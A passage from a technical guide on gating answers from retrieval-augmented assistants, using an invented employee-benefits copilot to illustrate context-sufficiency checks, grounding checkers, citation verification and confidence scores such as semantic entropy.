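| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |

Withholding every answer with insufficient context discards good answers along with the bad. On three public question sets, Joren and colleagues found that leading models correctly answered 35 to 62 per cent of the questions whose context their rater had marked insufficient. Often the model had learned the answer in training. In other cases, the documents supplied a missing fact and the model's training supplied the rest. Some questions were yes-or-no, so a guess had an even chance of being right, and sometimes the rater had wrongly marked the context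 insufficient.

Their remedy treats sufficiency as one piece of evidence. It combines the rater's label with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, using logistic regression, a standard method for turning several inputs into one probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁s + β₂v)))

Here s is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 otherwise, v is the model's self-rated confidence, and p is the estimated chance that the answer is right. The builder fits the three weights on marked answers and withholds any answer whose p is below a threshold. With invented weights of −2, 1.5 and 3 and a threshold of 0.65, the gate would release an answer if the model's confidence was at least 0.37 with sufficient context, or at least 0.87 with insufficient context.

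In most settings, this gate was more accurate than one that used confidence alone at the same coverage. Joren and colleagues report that the share of released answers that were right rose by 2 to 10 per cent for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The gain was largest for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on HotpotQA, whose questions often need two documents. On MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four steps, the same model was right only 18.4 per cent of the time. The regression there gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero, so the gate performed the same as one that used confidence alone.

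Whether a copilot should use this remedy depends on which sources it may answer from. A general research assistant benefits from a correct answer that draws partly on the model's training. The benefits copilot may answer only from plan documents, and a model's general knowledge of dental plans is no basis for telling an employee what their own plan covers. For such a copilot, insufficient context should be enough reason to withhold an answer. Withholding also loses fewer correct answers here, because the model can't have memorised private documents. In the table above, where the questions depended heavily on their context, the models were right on only 10 to 23 per cent of the insufficient cases. Stopping at this point also avoids generating a draft, which the combined method needs before it can measure the model's confidence.

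### How well newer models notice the gap

A separate check would be unnecessary if recent models, told to abstain when the documents fall short, did so reliably. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 30 models. They had language models introduce flaws into answerable questions or their documents, using 176 recipes. The flaws fall into six groups: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and requests for opinions or predictions that facts can't settle. Each comes in three strengths, and a competent model should still answer at the mildest.

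With a single document, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused correctly 73 per cent of the time. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1 per cent, and the best model was DeepSeek-R1 at 47.4 per cent. These scores understate how well the models abstained, because a refusal counted only if the model also named the right type of flaw. GPT-4o answered only 4.3 per cent of the single-document questions it should have refused, but it named the right type of flaw about half the time. It also refused more than 60 per cent of the questions it should have answered.

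Identifying the type of flaw matters if the gate uses it to decide what to do next. Missing information calls for another search, ambiguity for a question to the user, and a false premise for a correction. Muhamed and colleagues found that models tended to label other flaws as missing information. A gate that relied on those labels would keep searching when it should ask the employee which plan they meant.

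Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built the test in *EnterpriseRAG* from real questions in company search logs, in fields such as energy, law and finance. In 227 cases, the documents matched the topic but did not contain enough information to answer the question. The 13 models tested rejected between 6.6 and 42.7 per cent of these cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 rejected the most. In another 309 cases, the documents contradicted each other, and no model recognised more than 44.3 per cent of the conflicts.

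Some of the questions came with explicit instructions on how to handle gaps or conflicts. With these instructions, all 13 models recognised significantly more conflicts, but only two rejected significantly more unanswerable questions. Miao and colleagues did not assign the instructions at random, so other differences between the questions may explain part of this result. The pattern is still plausible, because a model can find a contradiction in the text, but nothing in the text marks a missing fact.

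The evidence on whether longer reasoning helps is mixed. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for up to 4,096 more tokens improved its refusal accuracy on RefusalBench by less than one percentage point. In EnterpriseRAG, however, the reasoning version of one large Qwen3 model rejected 18.1 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than the standard version did. More capable models than these are now available and may do better. A builder can check by testing them on a few dozen unanswerable questions from the copilot's own field.

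The case for a separate check is clearer with smaller models. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered in 40 to 99 per cent of such cases. The most cautious model also refused to answer in nearly 30 per cent of the cases where the evidence was sufficient.

Their alternative, RINSE, reads only the question and the passages and runs before the model drafts an answer. It checks whether the passages leave out part of what the question asks, stay on topic without offering any answer, or contain pieces of an answer that don't connect. Chen and colleagues illustrate the first failure with the question of when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director and another gives his year of birth. If a passage about the film's awards replaces the second, every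 passage is still relevant, but none gives the year.

RINSE has one component for each kind of failure and adds up their scores:

S = Σ (h − e − μ) / σ

For each component, h is the raw score and e corrects for the number of passages, since a longer set can score differently because of its length. Subtracting the mean μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ puts the three scores on the same scale. The largest component is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the whole check takes about 37 milliseconds on one graphics card.

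Chen and colleagues tested RINSE on pairs of cases that differed as little as possible, except that only one had sufficient evidence. RINSE gave that case the higher score 84 per cent of the time on average, and 68 per cent on its worst dataset. A leading commercial model, asked directly whether the evidence was enough, scored 78 per cent. These figures measure ranking, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier rater's 93 per cent accuracy, but they suggest that near misses are harder to detect than one would expect from that result. A builder could use RINSE to stop the clearest failures with little computation and send cases with middling scores to a larger rater.

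### Searching again or withholding

The retrieved context may be insufficient only because the search used the wrong words. In the braces example, the copilot found the right schedule once it added "dependants" to the query. The copilot can make such corrections reliably only if the check identifies what is missing.

Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *S2G-RAG*, train a small model to judge whether the text collected so far is enough to answer the question and, if not, to describe what is missing. The model must judge from that text alone. Its description has fields for the thing in question and the missing attribute. For the braces question, these might be "dental plan" and "orthodontic cover for dependants". The system appends them to the original question and searches again, up to four times. After each search, another model selects the useful sentences by number, so it can't alter their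 wording.

On HotpotQA, this system gave exactly the expected answer to 43.3 per cent of questions, compared with 32.7 per cent for an earlier method that also searched repeatedly. On TriviaQA, where one document is often enough, the difference was only 1.3 percentage points. The system answers after its last search whether or not it has found enough information, which suits a benchmark whose questions all have answers. A competence gate should withhold the answer if the information is still insufficient at that point.

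Repeated searching can make models less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions asked about the future or unsolved problems, had false premises, or left out a necessary detail, such as which Georgia the user meant. Access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, but lowered the abstention rate on the unanswerable ones from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent. When the researchers raised the search limit for one model, o4-mini, from zero to 19, its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, while its abstention kept getting worse.

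Part of the cause is that documents usually record what someone knows and rarely mention what nobody knows. Xie and colleagues sorted the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions and found that only 13 to 22 per cent contained any sign that the question had no answer. The models abstained about 90 per cent of the time or more when all the retrieved documents contained such a sign, but less than 20 per cent of the time when none did.

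A company can apply this by writing down what its plans exclude. If a document states that the medical plan doesn't pay for hearing aids, a question about that coverage becomes answerable. Generic warnings help less. Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents per question to the collection, and abstention rose by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the search seldom ranked them highly. Changing the prompt raised abstention more, by 11.5 points on average, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than 2 points. The changes were telling the models that they could abstain, showing them examples or having them first judge whether the question was answerable.

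More text can also worsen answers to answerable questions. On the Raspberry Pi, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 75 per cent of these questions correctly with three passages but only 52 per cent with five, although the search had found the right passage equally often. A gate should therefore search again only if the check identifies a missing fact that a document might contain. It should keep the useful sentences rather than whole documents, and stop when a search finds nothing new about that fact. Two or three attempts are a sensible starting limit for a benefits copilot, because its questions rarely need long chains of documents. If only the employee knows the missing detail, such as their grade or office, the gate should ask for it instead of searching again.

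### A missed document or a missing one

When a gate withholds an answer after several searches, the log looks the same whether the answer is missing from the collection or the search failed to find it. Maintainers need to know which happened, because writing or adding a document helps only if the answer is missing.

Retrieving more results for the same query often isn't enough to find missing documents, because a relevant one can be ranked hundreds of places down. In *Re:CAP*, Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) vary the query instead. Their audit first lists the topics covered in the copilot's original documents and answer. A language model then writes five new questions about relevant topics missing from the list, and the copilot's own search engine retrieves up to 50 documents for each. Another model judges whether each document adds something new. The audit repeats this up to three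 times. On MuSiQue, 29 per cent of the relevant documents it found were absent from the top 500 results of an ordinary keyword search.

Joshi and colleagues tested the audit on 91 questions by removing one, two or all of the needed passages from the retrieved set while leaving them in the collection. The audit recovered 98 to 100 per cent of the removed passages. It makes 250 to 500 model calls per question, at a typical cost of $0.59 to $2.05, so it suits a periodic sample but is far too expensive to run on every question.

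At JPMorgan Chase, where the researchers work, the audit found at least one new topic for nearly every query to two live systems. Finding a new topic is the audit's measure of success, but it doesn't show that the original answer lacked support, since almost any answer could cover more. When an answer was withheld, it is useful to give the newly found documents to the sufficiency rater. If the context now passes, the search had missed something, and the maintainers can look for the cause, such as a schedule that uses "dependants" where employees say "children".

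If the context still fails, the answer is probably missing from the collection, but the audit can't confirm this. It uses the same search engine as the copilot, so it misses any document that the engine can't find with the new questions. On the question sets with few known relevant documents, 95 per cent of the relevant documents the audit missed had never appeared among its candidates. Someone in the benefits office should therefore check a few of these cases by hand before anyone writes a new policy page. The audit should also run with the original user's access rights. Otherwise it may report a search failure when the search correctly withheld a confidential document.

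## Checking the drafted answer against its sources

After the scope and sufficiency checks, the invented benefits log still has 84 wrong answers among about 673 drafts. In about 66 of these, such as the age limit of 21 in the braces example, the retrieved documents could have settled the question. Newer models still make such errors. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard for document summaries on which the newest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, hallucinated between 6.5 and 19.2 per cent of the time in October 2026. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6 per cent.

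### From claims to a decision

The gate starts by splitting the draft into claims, because a sentence can be partly right and partly wrong. Suppose the benefits copilot drafts this reply about the braces: "Yes, the dental plan covers orthodontic treatment for your daughter. It pays half the cost until she turns 21." A language model can split this into three claims and replace words such as "it" and "she" so that each claim makes sense alone. The gate then finds the passages closest to each claim, and a checker scores how well those passages support the claim. The closest passage for all three claims is one line of the dental schedule: "Orthodontic treatment for employees' children under 19: the plan pays 50 per cent." The scores below are invented.

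| Claim | Does the schedule support it? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The dental plan covers orthodontic treatment for employees' children. | Yes | 0.97 |
| The plan pays half the cost. | Yes | 0.95 |
| Cover lasts until the child turns 21. | No, the limit is 19 | 0.05 |

The gate must now combine the scores. Their average is 0.66, so a gate with a threshold of 0.6 would release the answer with the wrong age limit. Averaging becomes less reliable at catching an error as answers get longer. If the copilot added six more well-supported claims, the average would rise to about 0.86, while the lowest score would stay at 0.05. Using the lowest score also fits the definition of a grounded answer, which requires support for every claim. An average is more useful for comparing two versions of a copilot than for deciding whether to release one answer.

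Taking the lowest score makes answers with more claims more likely to be wrongly rejected, because the checker can make a mistake on any of them. If a checker accepts 89 per cent of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will pass only 70 per cent of answers with three supported claims and 31 per cent of those with ten. Real errors probably cluster in difficult documents, which makes the loss smaller. Still, it makes sense to test a failed claim with a second checker before withholding the answer. Hobbs and Hinson's commercial checker, GauntletScore, counts a contradiction only if two of its three models agree on it.

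Splitting a claim into parts is most useful when a long text has one wrong detail. Hobbs and Hinson tested their system on summaries of full-length news articles, including 57 summaries that the articles didn't support. One of the system's models, which checked each summary as a whole, caught 21 of the 57. The full system, which checks a claim in parts, caught 33, which is still only 58 per cent.

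The checker's accuracy also depends on which passages it receives. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had six language models check claims from answers to Japanese questions about misleading social-media posts. The models did worse when they had to find the relevant content in longer or multiple sources. A gate should therefore send the checker a few well-chosen passages, and send them together because some claims need two. All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. If a builder can use a stronger checker on only one claim per answer, that claim should be one that directly answers the question.

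If every claim passes, the gate releases the answer. If an incidental claim fails, such as an unsupported opening time for the benefits office, the gate can remove it and release the rest. Removing the third claim from the braces reply would be a mistake, because the reply would then promise half the cost of orthodontic treatment with no age limit, and the parent of a 20-year-old would be misled just as badly. When the failed claim is a condition, an amount or a deadline, the gate should ask for a new draft that includes the contradicting passage, check that draft, and withhold the answer if it also fails.

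### Amazon Bedrock's contextual grounding check

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running language models, offers a ready-made check of this kind, described in AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. The developer supplies the source text, the user's question and the drafted answer. Bedrock then returns a grounding score, which measures whether the source supports the answer, and a relevance score, which measures whether the answer addresses the question.

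In AWS's example, the source gives London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and the user asks about Japan. The answer "The capital of Japan is London" is relevant but has a low grounding score, while "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but has a low relevance score. A gate needs both scores because a copilot can repeat its documents accurately without answering the question.

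The builder sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for each score. Bedrock doesn't accept a threshold of 1, which would block everything. If both thresholds are 0.7, Bedrock blocks any answer that scores below 0.7 on either measure and shows a message the builder wrote in advance. It can also report the scores without blocking anything, so the builder can try the check on live traffic first.

Bedrock has two versions of the check. The Classic tier lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. The Standard tier allows for both, and gives more consistent scores to answers that say the same thing in different words. It requires the builder to let AWS process requests in other regions, which may conflict with a company's rules on where employee data can go. The same answer can receive different scores in the two tiers,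 so a threshold that works in one may not work in the other. Classic is the default, and a builder who updates a Standard check without specifying the tier switches it back to Classic.

Bedrock gives one grounding score for the whole answer. A gate can identify which claim failed by running the check on each claim separately, since Bedrock also accepts text that another program supplies.

The check runs only on the output, so the copilot has to generate a full draft before Bedrock can reject it. This is a problem with streaming, where the user sees each piece of the answer as soon as the model produces it. Bedrock scores relevance in chunks and treats the whole answer as relevant if any chunk is, so it can't classify an answer as irrelevant until the last chunk arrives. By then the user may have read the whole answer.

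Streaming causes problems for other answer checks too. In the braces reply, the wrong age limit comes at the end, after the user has seen "Yes". Releasing each sentence once it passes would shorten the wait but wouldn't solve this, because a later sentence may contain the condition that makes an earlier one safe to rely on. For short answers, the gate should hold the whole draft until the check finishes.

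Checking a drafted answer can add little delay. Decision models choose from a fixed set of verdicts and give a probability for each instead of writing text. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that these models took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds per call, compared with 1.6 to 2.6 seconds for gpt-6-sol, a general language model. A gate can also limit the delay by checking several claims at the same time.

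### How accurate the checkers are

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* introduces the main public ranking of support checkers. The underlying test now combines 11 datasets of claims, source documents and human labels. It scores each checker by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

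In mid-November 2026, the best published average was 79.5 per cent, from Nimble-v4-max, a decision model with 27 billion parameters. GauntletScore also reached 79.5. On a sample of about 3,000 claims, it scored 80.0 and a leading general language model scored 79.6, well within the margin of error. By this measure, large general models and cheaper specialised ones are wrong about equally often, roughly one time in five.

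Checkers with similar accuracy can still make very different mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested checkers on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, where annotators had marked content that conflicted with the source or went beyond it. Three checkers had balanced accuracies between 82.5 and 82.7 per cent. The table shows their error rates and how those errors would affect the 673 benefits drafts, assuming that a draft is wrong exactly when the documents don't support it.

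| Checker | Unsupported answers missed | Supported answers rejected | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 589 | 84 | 12.5% |
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 570 | 26 | 4.4% |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 504 | 17 | 3.3% |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 419 | 5 | 1.2% |

Decider and Jev are decision models. Compared with Decider, gpt-6-sol would stop 21 more wrong answers and 151 more right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which balanced accuracy doesn't measure.

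Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, found a similar pattern on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8 per cent and Jev 73.3, but Astra accepted 14.1 per cent of the unsupported claims and Jev 23.2 per cent. The reported figures imply that Astra rejected about 27 per cent of the supported claims and Jev about 18 per cent. Giving Astra more reasoning effort raised its score by only 0.3 points.

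Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims, and Astra cost $8.93. If each of the 673 benefits drafts contained three claims, checking them all would cost 10 cents with Jev and $18 with Astra. A benefits office could afford even Astra, though a public search engine perhaps could not. When do Rosario and Atef sent Astra only the claims on which Jev was unsure, they matched Astra's accuracy at a third of the cost, but sending a similar share of claims at random did just as well.

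A small checker can be stricter than a language model used as a judge. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) applied both kinds to the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. MiniCheck, a small model trained for the task, flagged 28.8 per cent as unsupported, while the language model flagged 11.0 per cent. Only 8.7 per cent were flagged by both. A copilot's reported rate of unsupported claims therefore means little without the name of the checker and its error rates. The builder has to measure how often the checker flags supported claims and how often it misses unsupported ones, using marked drafts from the same copilot.

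### Which errors are hardest to identify

Benchmarks usually test only whether a claim has support. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) also tested whether models could identify what was wrong with it. They had language models insert six types of error into correct summaries, checked the test set by hand, and trained two models with 8 billion parameters to find the evidence, name the error and correct it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model named the right error type. GPT-4o had one worked example in its prompt and GPT-5 had none, which was the better setting for each.

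| Type of error | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Trained 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action, or a forecast stated as fact | 84.7 | 63.5 | 93.5 |
| Wrong person or thing | 61.9 | 57.1 | 91.7 |
| Wrong time, place or other circumstance | 44.8 | 62.1 | 87.5 |
| Pronoun or description tied to the wrong thing | 75.0 | 42.2 | 100.0 |
| Reversed order or cause | 0.0 | 16.7 | 88.9 |
| Information added from outside the source | 94.7 | 60.5 | 96.8 |
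| No error | 91.7 | 41.3 | 88.0 |

GPT-4o may have detected some errors of reversed order or cause but put them in another category, so its zero for this type doesn't mean it missed them all. The low scores for circumstances and reversals are still worrying for a benefits copilot, because employees often ask about dates and the order of steps, such as whether they must get approval before treatment or can apply afterwards.

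The trained model had an advantage because the same process produced the errors in its training data and in the test. When a different language model inserted the test errors, the trained model's average fell from 92 to 82 per cent, though the best general model scored only 45. The gap disappeared on six other benchmarks that tested only whether a claim had support, where the average macro-F1 was 85.9 for GPT-5, 83.7 for the trained model and 81.4 for MiniCheck.

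The training also taught the models to work sentence by sentence. Without this step, the average score of the other trained model fell from 91 to 61 per cent. Both models took more than half a minute per case to write the evidence, explanation and correction. That is too slow for most live answers but acceptable for reviewing withheld ones, where a maintainer wants to know what went wrong.

### Checking citations before the answer exists

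Users can verify an answer if each claim links to the right source. In *EvidenT*, Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026) piloted a company assistant with 55 users, who asked it about 4,000 questions in a month. The assistant sometimes invented plausible web addresses. It also sometimes cited a real document that didn't contain the text in question, which the researchers call citation drift. Even when it cited the right document, users had trouble finding the relevant passage in a long page.

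EvidenT, the system they built in response, checks the evidence before the model writes the answer. A language model copies relevant passages word for word from the retrieved documents and gives the address of each. An ordinary program then measures how much of each passage really occurs in the document at that address:

overlap = (five-word sequences shared with the document) / (all five-word sequences in the passage)

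If the overlap is above 0.7, the program keeps the passage. If it is lower but above zero, the program cuts the passage down to the matching part. An overlap of zero suggests citation drift, so the program searches the other retrieved documents, corrects the address if it finds a match there, and otherwise drops the passage. The program then calls the language model a second time to write the answer from the remaining passages only. In the interface, each citation links to the highlighted text in the source.

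Kabra and colleagues compared EvidenT with two prompts on about 500 questions from the pilot, using Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The table gives percentages of answers.

| Method | Cites a document chosen by experts, 8B | Same, 70B | Cites an address outside the retrieved documents, 8B | Same, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for citations | 52 | 73 | 31 | 18 |
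| Prompt asking for one after every sentence | 47 | 71 | 54 | 23 |
| EvidenT | 77 | 93 | 0 | 0 |

Requiring a citation for every sentence increased the number of invented addresses, perhaps because the model had to cite something even when it had nothing suitable. EvidenT removed them with a simple text comparison and raised the average response time from about 10 to 12 seconds. It found a wrong address in 24 per cent of cases with the smaller model and 14 per cent with the larger, so citation drift was common before correction.

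The overlap test can miss a wrong number, which matters for benefits questions. A passage of 24 words has 20 five-word sequences, and changing one word affects at most five of them. If the model copied the dental schedule but wrote "21" instead of "19", the overlap would still be at least 0.75 and the program would keep the passage. A builder can prevent this by taking the matching text from the document itself, or by requiring every number in the passage to appear in the matching text.

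EvidenT also suits only answers that closely follow the documents' wording. About 98 per cent of the ten-word sequences in its answers appeared in the cited documents. A copilot that must compare two plans or apply a rule to someone's circumstances will write sentences that appear in no document, and those need a checker that can assess meaning.

### When support is not enough

A support checker tests whether the documents back up a claim, not whether the claim is true. The answer "12" from the outdated physiotherapy leaflet would pass with a high score. To reduce this risk, the gate can require each supporting passage to come from a document in force on the relevant date. Conversely, Do Rosario and Atef count a true claim as unsupported if the document doesn't establish it, and the benefits log follows the same convention.

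An answer can also mislead by omission. Suppose a new employee asks whether the plan covers physiotherapy, and the copilot replies that it covers 8 sessions a year. The documents support this, but a later clause excludes the first six months of employment. Checking each claim separately won't reveal the omission, because every claim is correct.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well language models find errors in written chains of reasoning. Omissions were the hardest type of error for every model to find. With a generic prompt, one model found 31 per cent of omissions. With a prompt that described the types of error, it found 79 per cent. Both prompts produced false alarms on 20 per cent of sound chains. With a prompt aimed at omissions, it found 90 per cent but raised false alarms on half of the sound chains. For a benefits copilot, it may work better to ask only whether the passages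 contain a condition or exception that would change the answer for this employee.

That question helps only if the search has retrieved the exception. Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, note that a missing passage leads directly to incomplete guidance in regulated work. They divided European drone rules by hand into one searchable chunk per article or guidance entry, to keep each legal unit whole. A benefits office could do the same with its plan documents and attach exceptions from other pages to the rules they limit.

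Support checkers can also reject sound inferences. If an employee says that the braces will cost $3,000, the copilot can calculate that the plan will pay $1,500, but no document contains that figure. Bedrock's Classic tier would lower the score because of this. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), the language model Llama 3.3 often marked claims as false because of even slight rounding, until the researchers changed its prompt to allow small differences. Hobbs and Hinson added a rule to their system to compare the numbers in a claim with those in its source. It caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

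A builder can avoid many of these rejections by giving the checker an additional source containing the facts the user supplied, such as the cost of the braces or the daughter's age. Bedrock accepts several sources and evaluates them together. An ordinary program should do the arithmetic and pass the result to the checker as another source, so the checker only has to confirm that the copilot applied the right rule.

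## Estimating whether the answer is right

Support checkers miss some wrong answers, and they can't assess an answer that draws on the model's own training. A confidence score gives the gate separate evidence. It can come from the probabilities the model computes while writing, from the model's rating of its own answer, from the variation between repeated answers, or from the model's internal state. These sources differ greatly in how much computation they need, and many commercial models expose only some of them.

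### How researchers compare confidence scores

The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and scores that rank every right answer above every wrong one give 1.

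AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that rated every right answer at 99 per cent and every wrong one at 98 would have a perfect AUROC, even though 98 per cent is a misleading figure for a wrong answer. A score is calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers that score 0.8 are right. A percentage shown to users has to be calibrated, but a gate can use an uncalibrated score because the builder can choose the threshold from answers already marked right or wrong.

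### Scores from a single answer

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes. The mean token log-probability of an answer with n tokens is

s = (1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is everything in the prompt and yₜ is the token at position t. Dividing by n prevents long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long. Zhang and colleagues average only over the tokens of the final answer and leave out any reasoning before it. The score needs no extra model calls, but the provider must return token probabilities.

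As with the claim scores, averaging can hide a single error. If 20 tokens of the braces reply each have a probability of 0.99 and the age limit has only 0.4, the geometric mean is still about 0.95. A builder can avoid this by scoring amounts, dates and age limits separately.

Small models can also assign very high probabilities to wrong answers. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a 0.5-billion-parameter model chose option D in a multiple-choice question with almost no token-level uncertainty, but the correct answer was B. Five repeated attempts gave D, A, B, D and C.

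Reasoning can reverse what a high score indicates. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer log-probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on. A builder who turns reasoning on therefore has to test again how the score relates to correctness, even if the model is otherwise unchanged.

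Another obstacle is that some models don't return token log-probabilities. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Claude has never returned them, Gemini returned them at version 2.5 Pro but not at 3.1 Pro, and GPT models up to 5.4 returned them. *VERDI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini returns them only with reasoning turned off.

Stated confidence works with any model, because the gate only has to prompt the model for a percentage. The model can give it with the answer or beforehand. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) has models estimate their chance of success before they attempt a problem. The prompt tells the model not to solve the problem, and to consider how many steps the problem needs and what could go wrong.

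The percentages often rank answers poorly. On mathematics problems in *When Words Fall Short* (2026), the AUROC was 0.58 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.64 for GPT-5 mini and 0.69 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Larger commercial models may do somewhat better. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested models on finding the right place to click on a screen, and the average was 0.68 for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.60 for general open models. Gemini reached 0.97 on one dataset, so a poor average doesn't rule out a good result on a particular task.

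P(True) turns the question into a choice between two options. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question and its own proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. The score is the relative probability of the word "True":

P(True) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where a and b are the log-probabilities of "True" and "False". This takes one short extra call and access to the probabilities of those two words.

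Without worked examples in the prompt, most scores were close to 0.5. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it rated one of them helped considerably with short answers, but less with long ones such as computer programs. For the braces question, the prompt could list the age limits from several drafts and then ask whether 21 is right.

Before the model generates an answer, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", estimates whether it can answer the question. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, for example, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They trained the model, with an added output for this score, to predict the label. Training requires access to the model's weights, but at run time the score is available as soon as the model has read the question.

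After training on trivia questions, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia but only 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage. Training on those tasks as well raised the last two figures to 0.88 and 0.85. A benefits copilot would therefore need benefits questions in its training data.

P(IK) also changes with the documents in the prompt. For a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18 to 78 per cent when the researchers added the relevant encyclopedia article. P(IK) might therefore be useful for checking retrieved passages. However, the researchers compared the right article with no article, and it is harder for the gate to detect a passage that is on the right topic but lacks the answer. In a related mathematics test, misleading hints also raised P(IK) somewhat.

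### Asking the same question ten times

If a model gives a different answer each time, most of its answers must be wrong. Self-consistency samples several answers and measures the share that agree with the most common one. It needs only the text of the answers. The program must recognise that "until the child turns 19" and "children under 19" mean the same thing, because a plain text comparison would count them as a disagreement.

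Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sort the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question, and a language model can test this. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c. The standard version adds up the probabilities of the sampled texts in each group. A simpler version uses the share of samples in the group, which requires no token probabilities and performed about as well.

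Suppose the gate asks ten times when cover for braces ends. Seven answers mean 19, two mean 21 and one means 26. The entropy is

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Full agreement gives 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30. Entropy also distinguishes cases with the same level of agreement. If the other three answers all meant 21, agreement would still be 70 per cent, but the entropy would fall to 0.61.

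Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping the answers. The models had up to 70 billion parameters and are now old. Farquhar and colleagues left out the source passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. Their results therefore apply more directly to a copilot that answers from its model's training than to one that answers from plan documents.

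Zhang and colleagues compared scores, also without documents, using each to withhold the same number of answers. On average, 59 per cent of the answers withheld using mean log-probability were wrong, compared with 75 per cent for P(True) and 85 per cent for semantic entropy. This share is the q in the earlier formula for risk, so with the same number of answers withheld, a higher share means fewer wrong answers reach users.

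Sampling takes the most computation of these methods. Ten samples mean ten more drafts per question, and sorting them takes between nine comparisons (if they all agree) and 45 (if they all differ). Each comparison tests entailment in both directions. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids sampling at run time by training a simple classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state.

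The grouping can also be too strict. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers gave the year a television service launched and others gave the full date, so the method put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer. For long answers, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. A gate that already splits drafts into claims could apply this method only to claims that contain an amount, a date or a condition.

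If the gate reports agreement as a percentage, it should measure that agreement on new samples. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain that the most common answer in a small sample tends to be overrepresented. They therefore choose the answer from one set of samples and measure its frequency in another. If seven of the first ten answers mean 19 but six of the next ten do, the confidence is 60 per cent. In tests on five commercial models, this method was better calibrated than the models' stated confidence in most cases.

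### Errors that repeat

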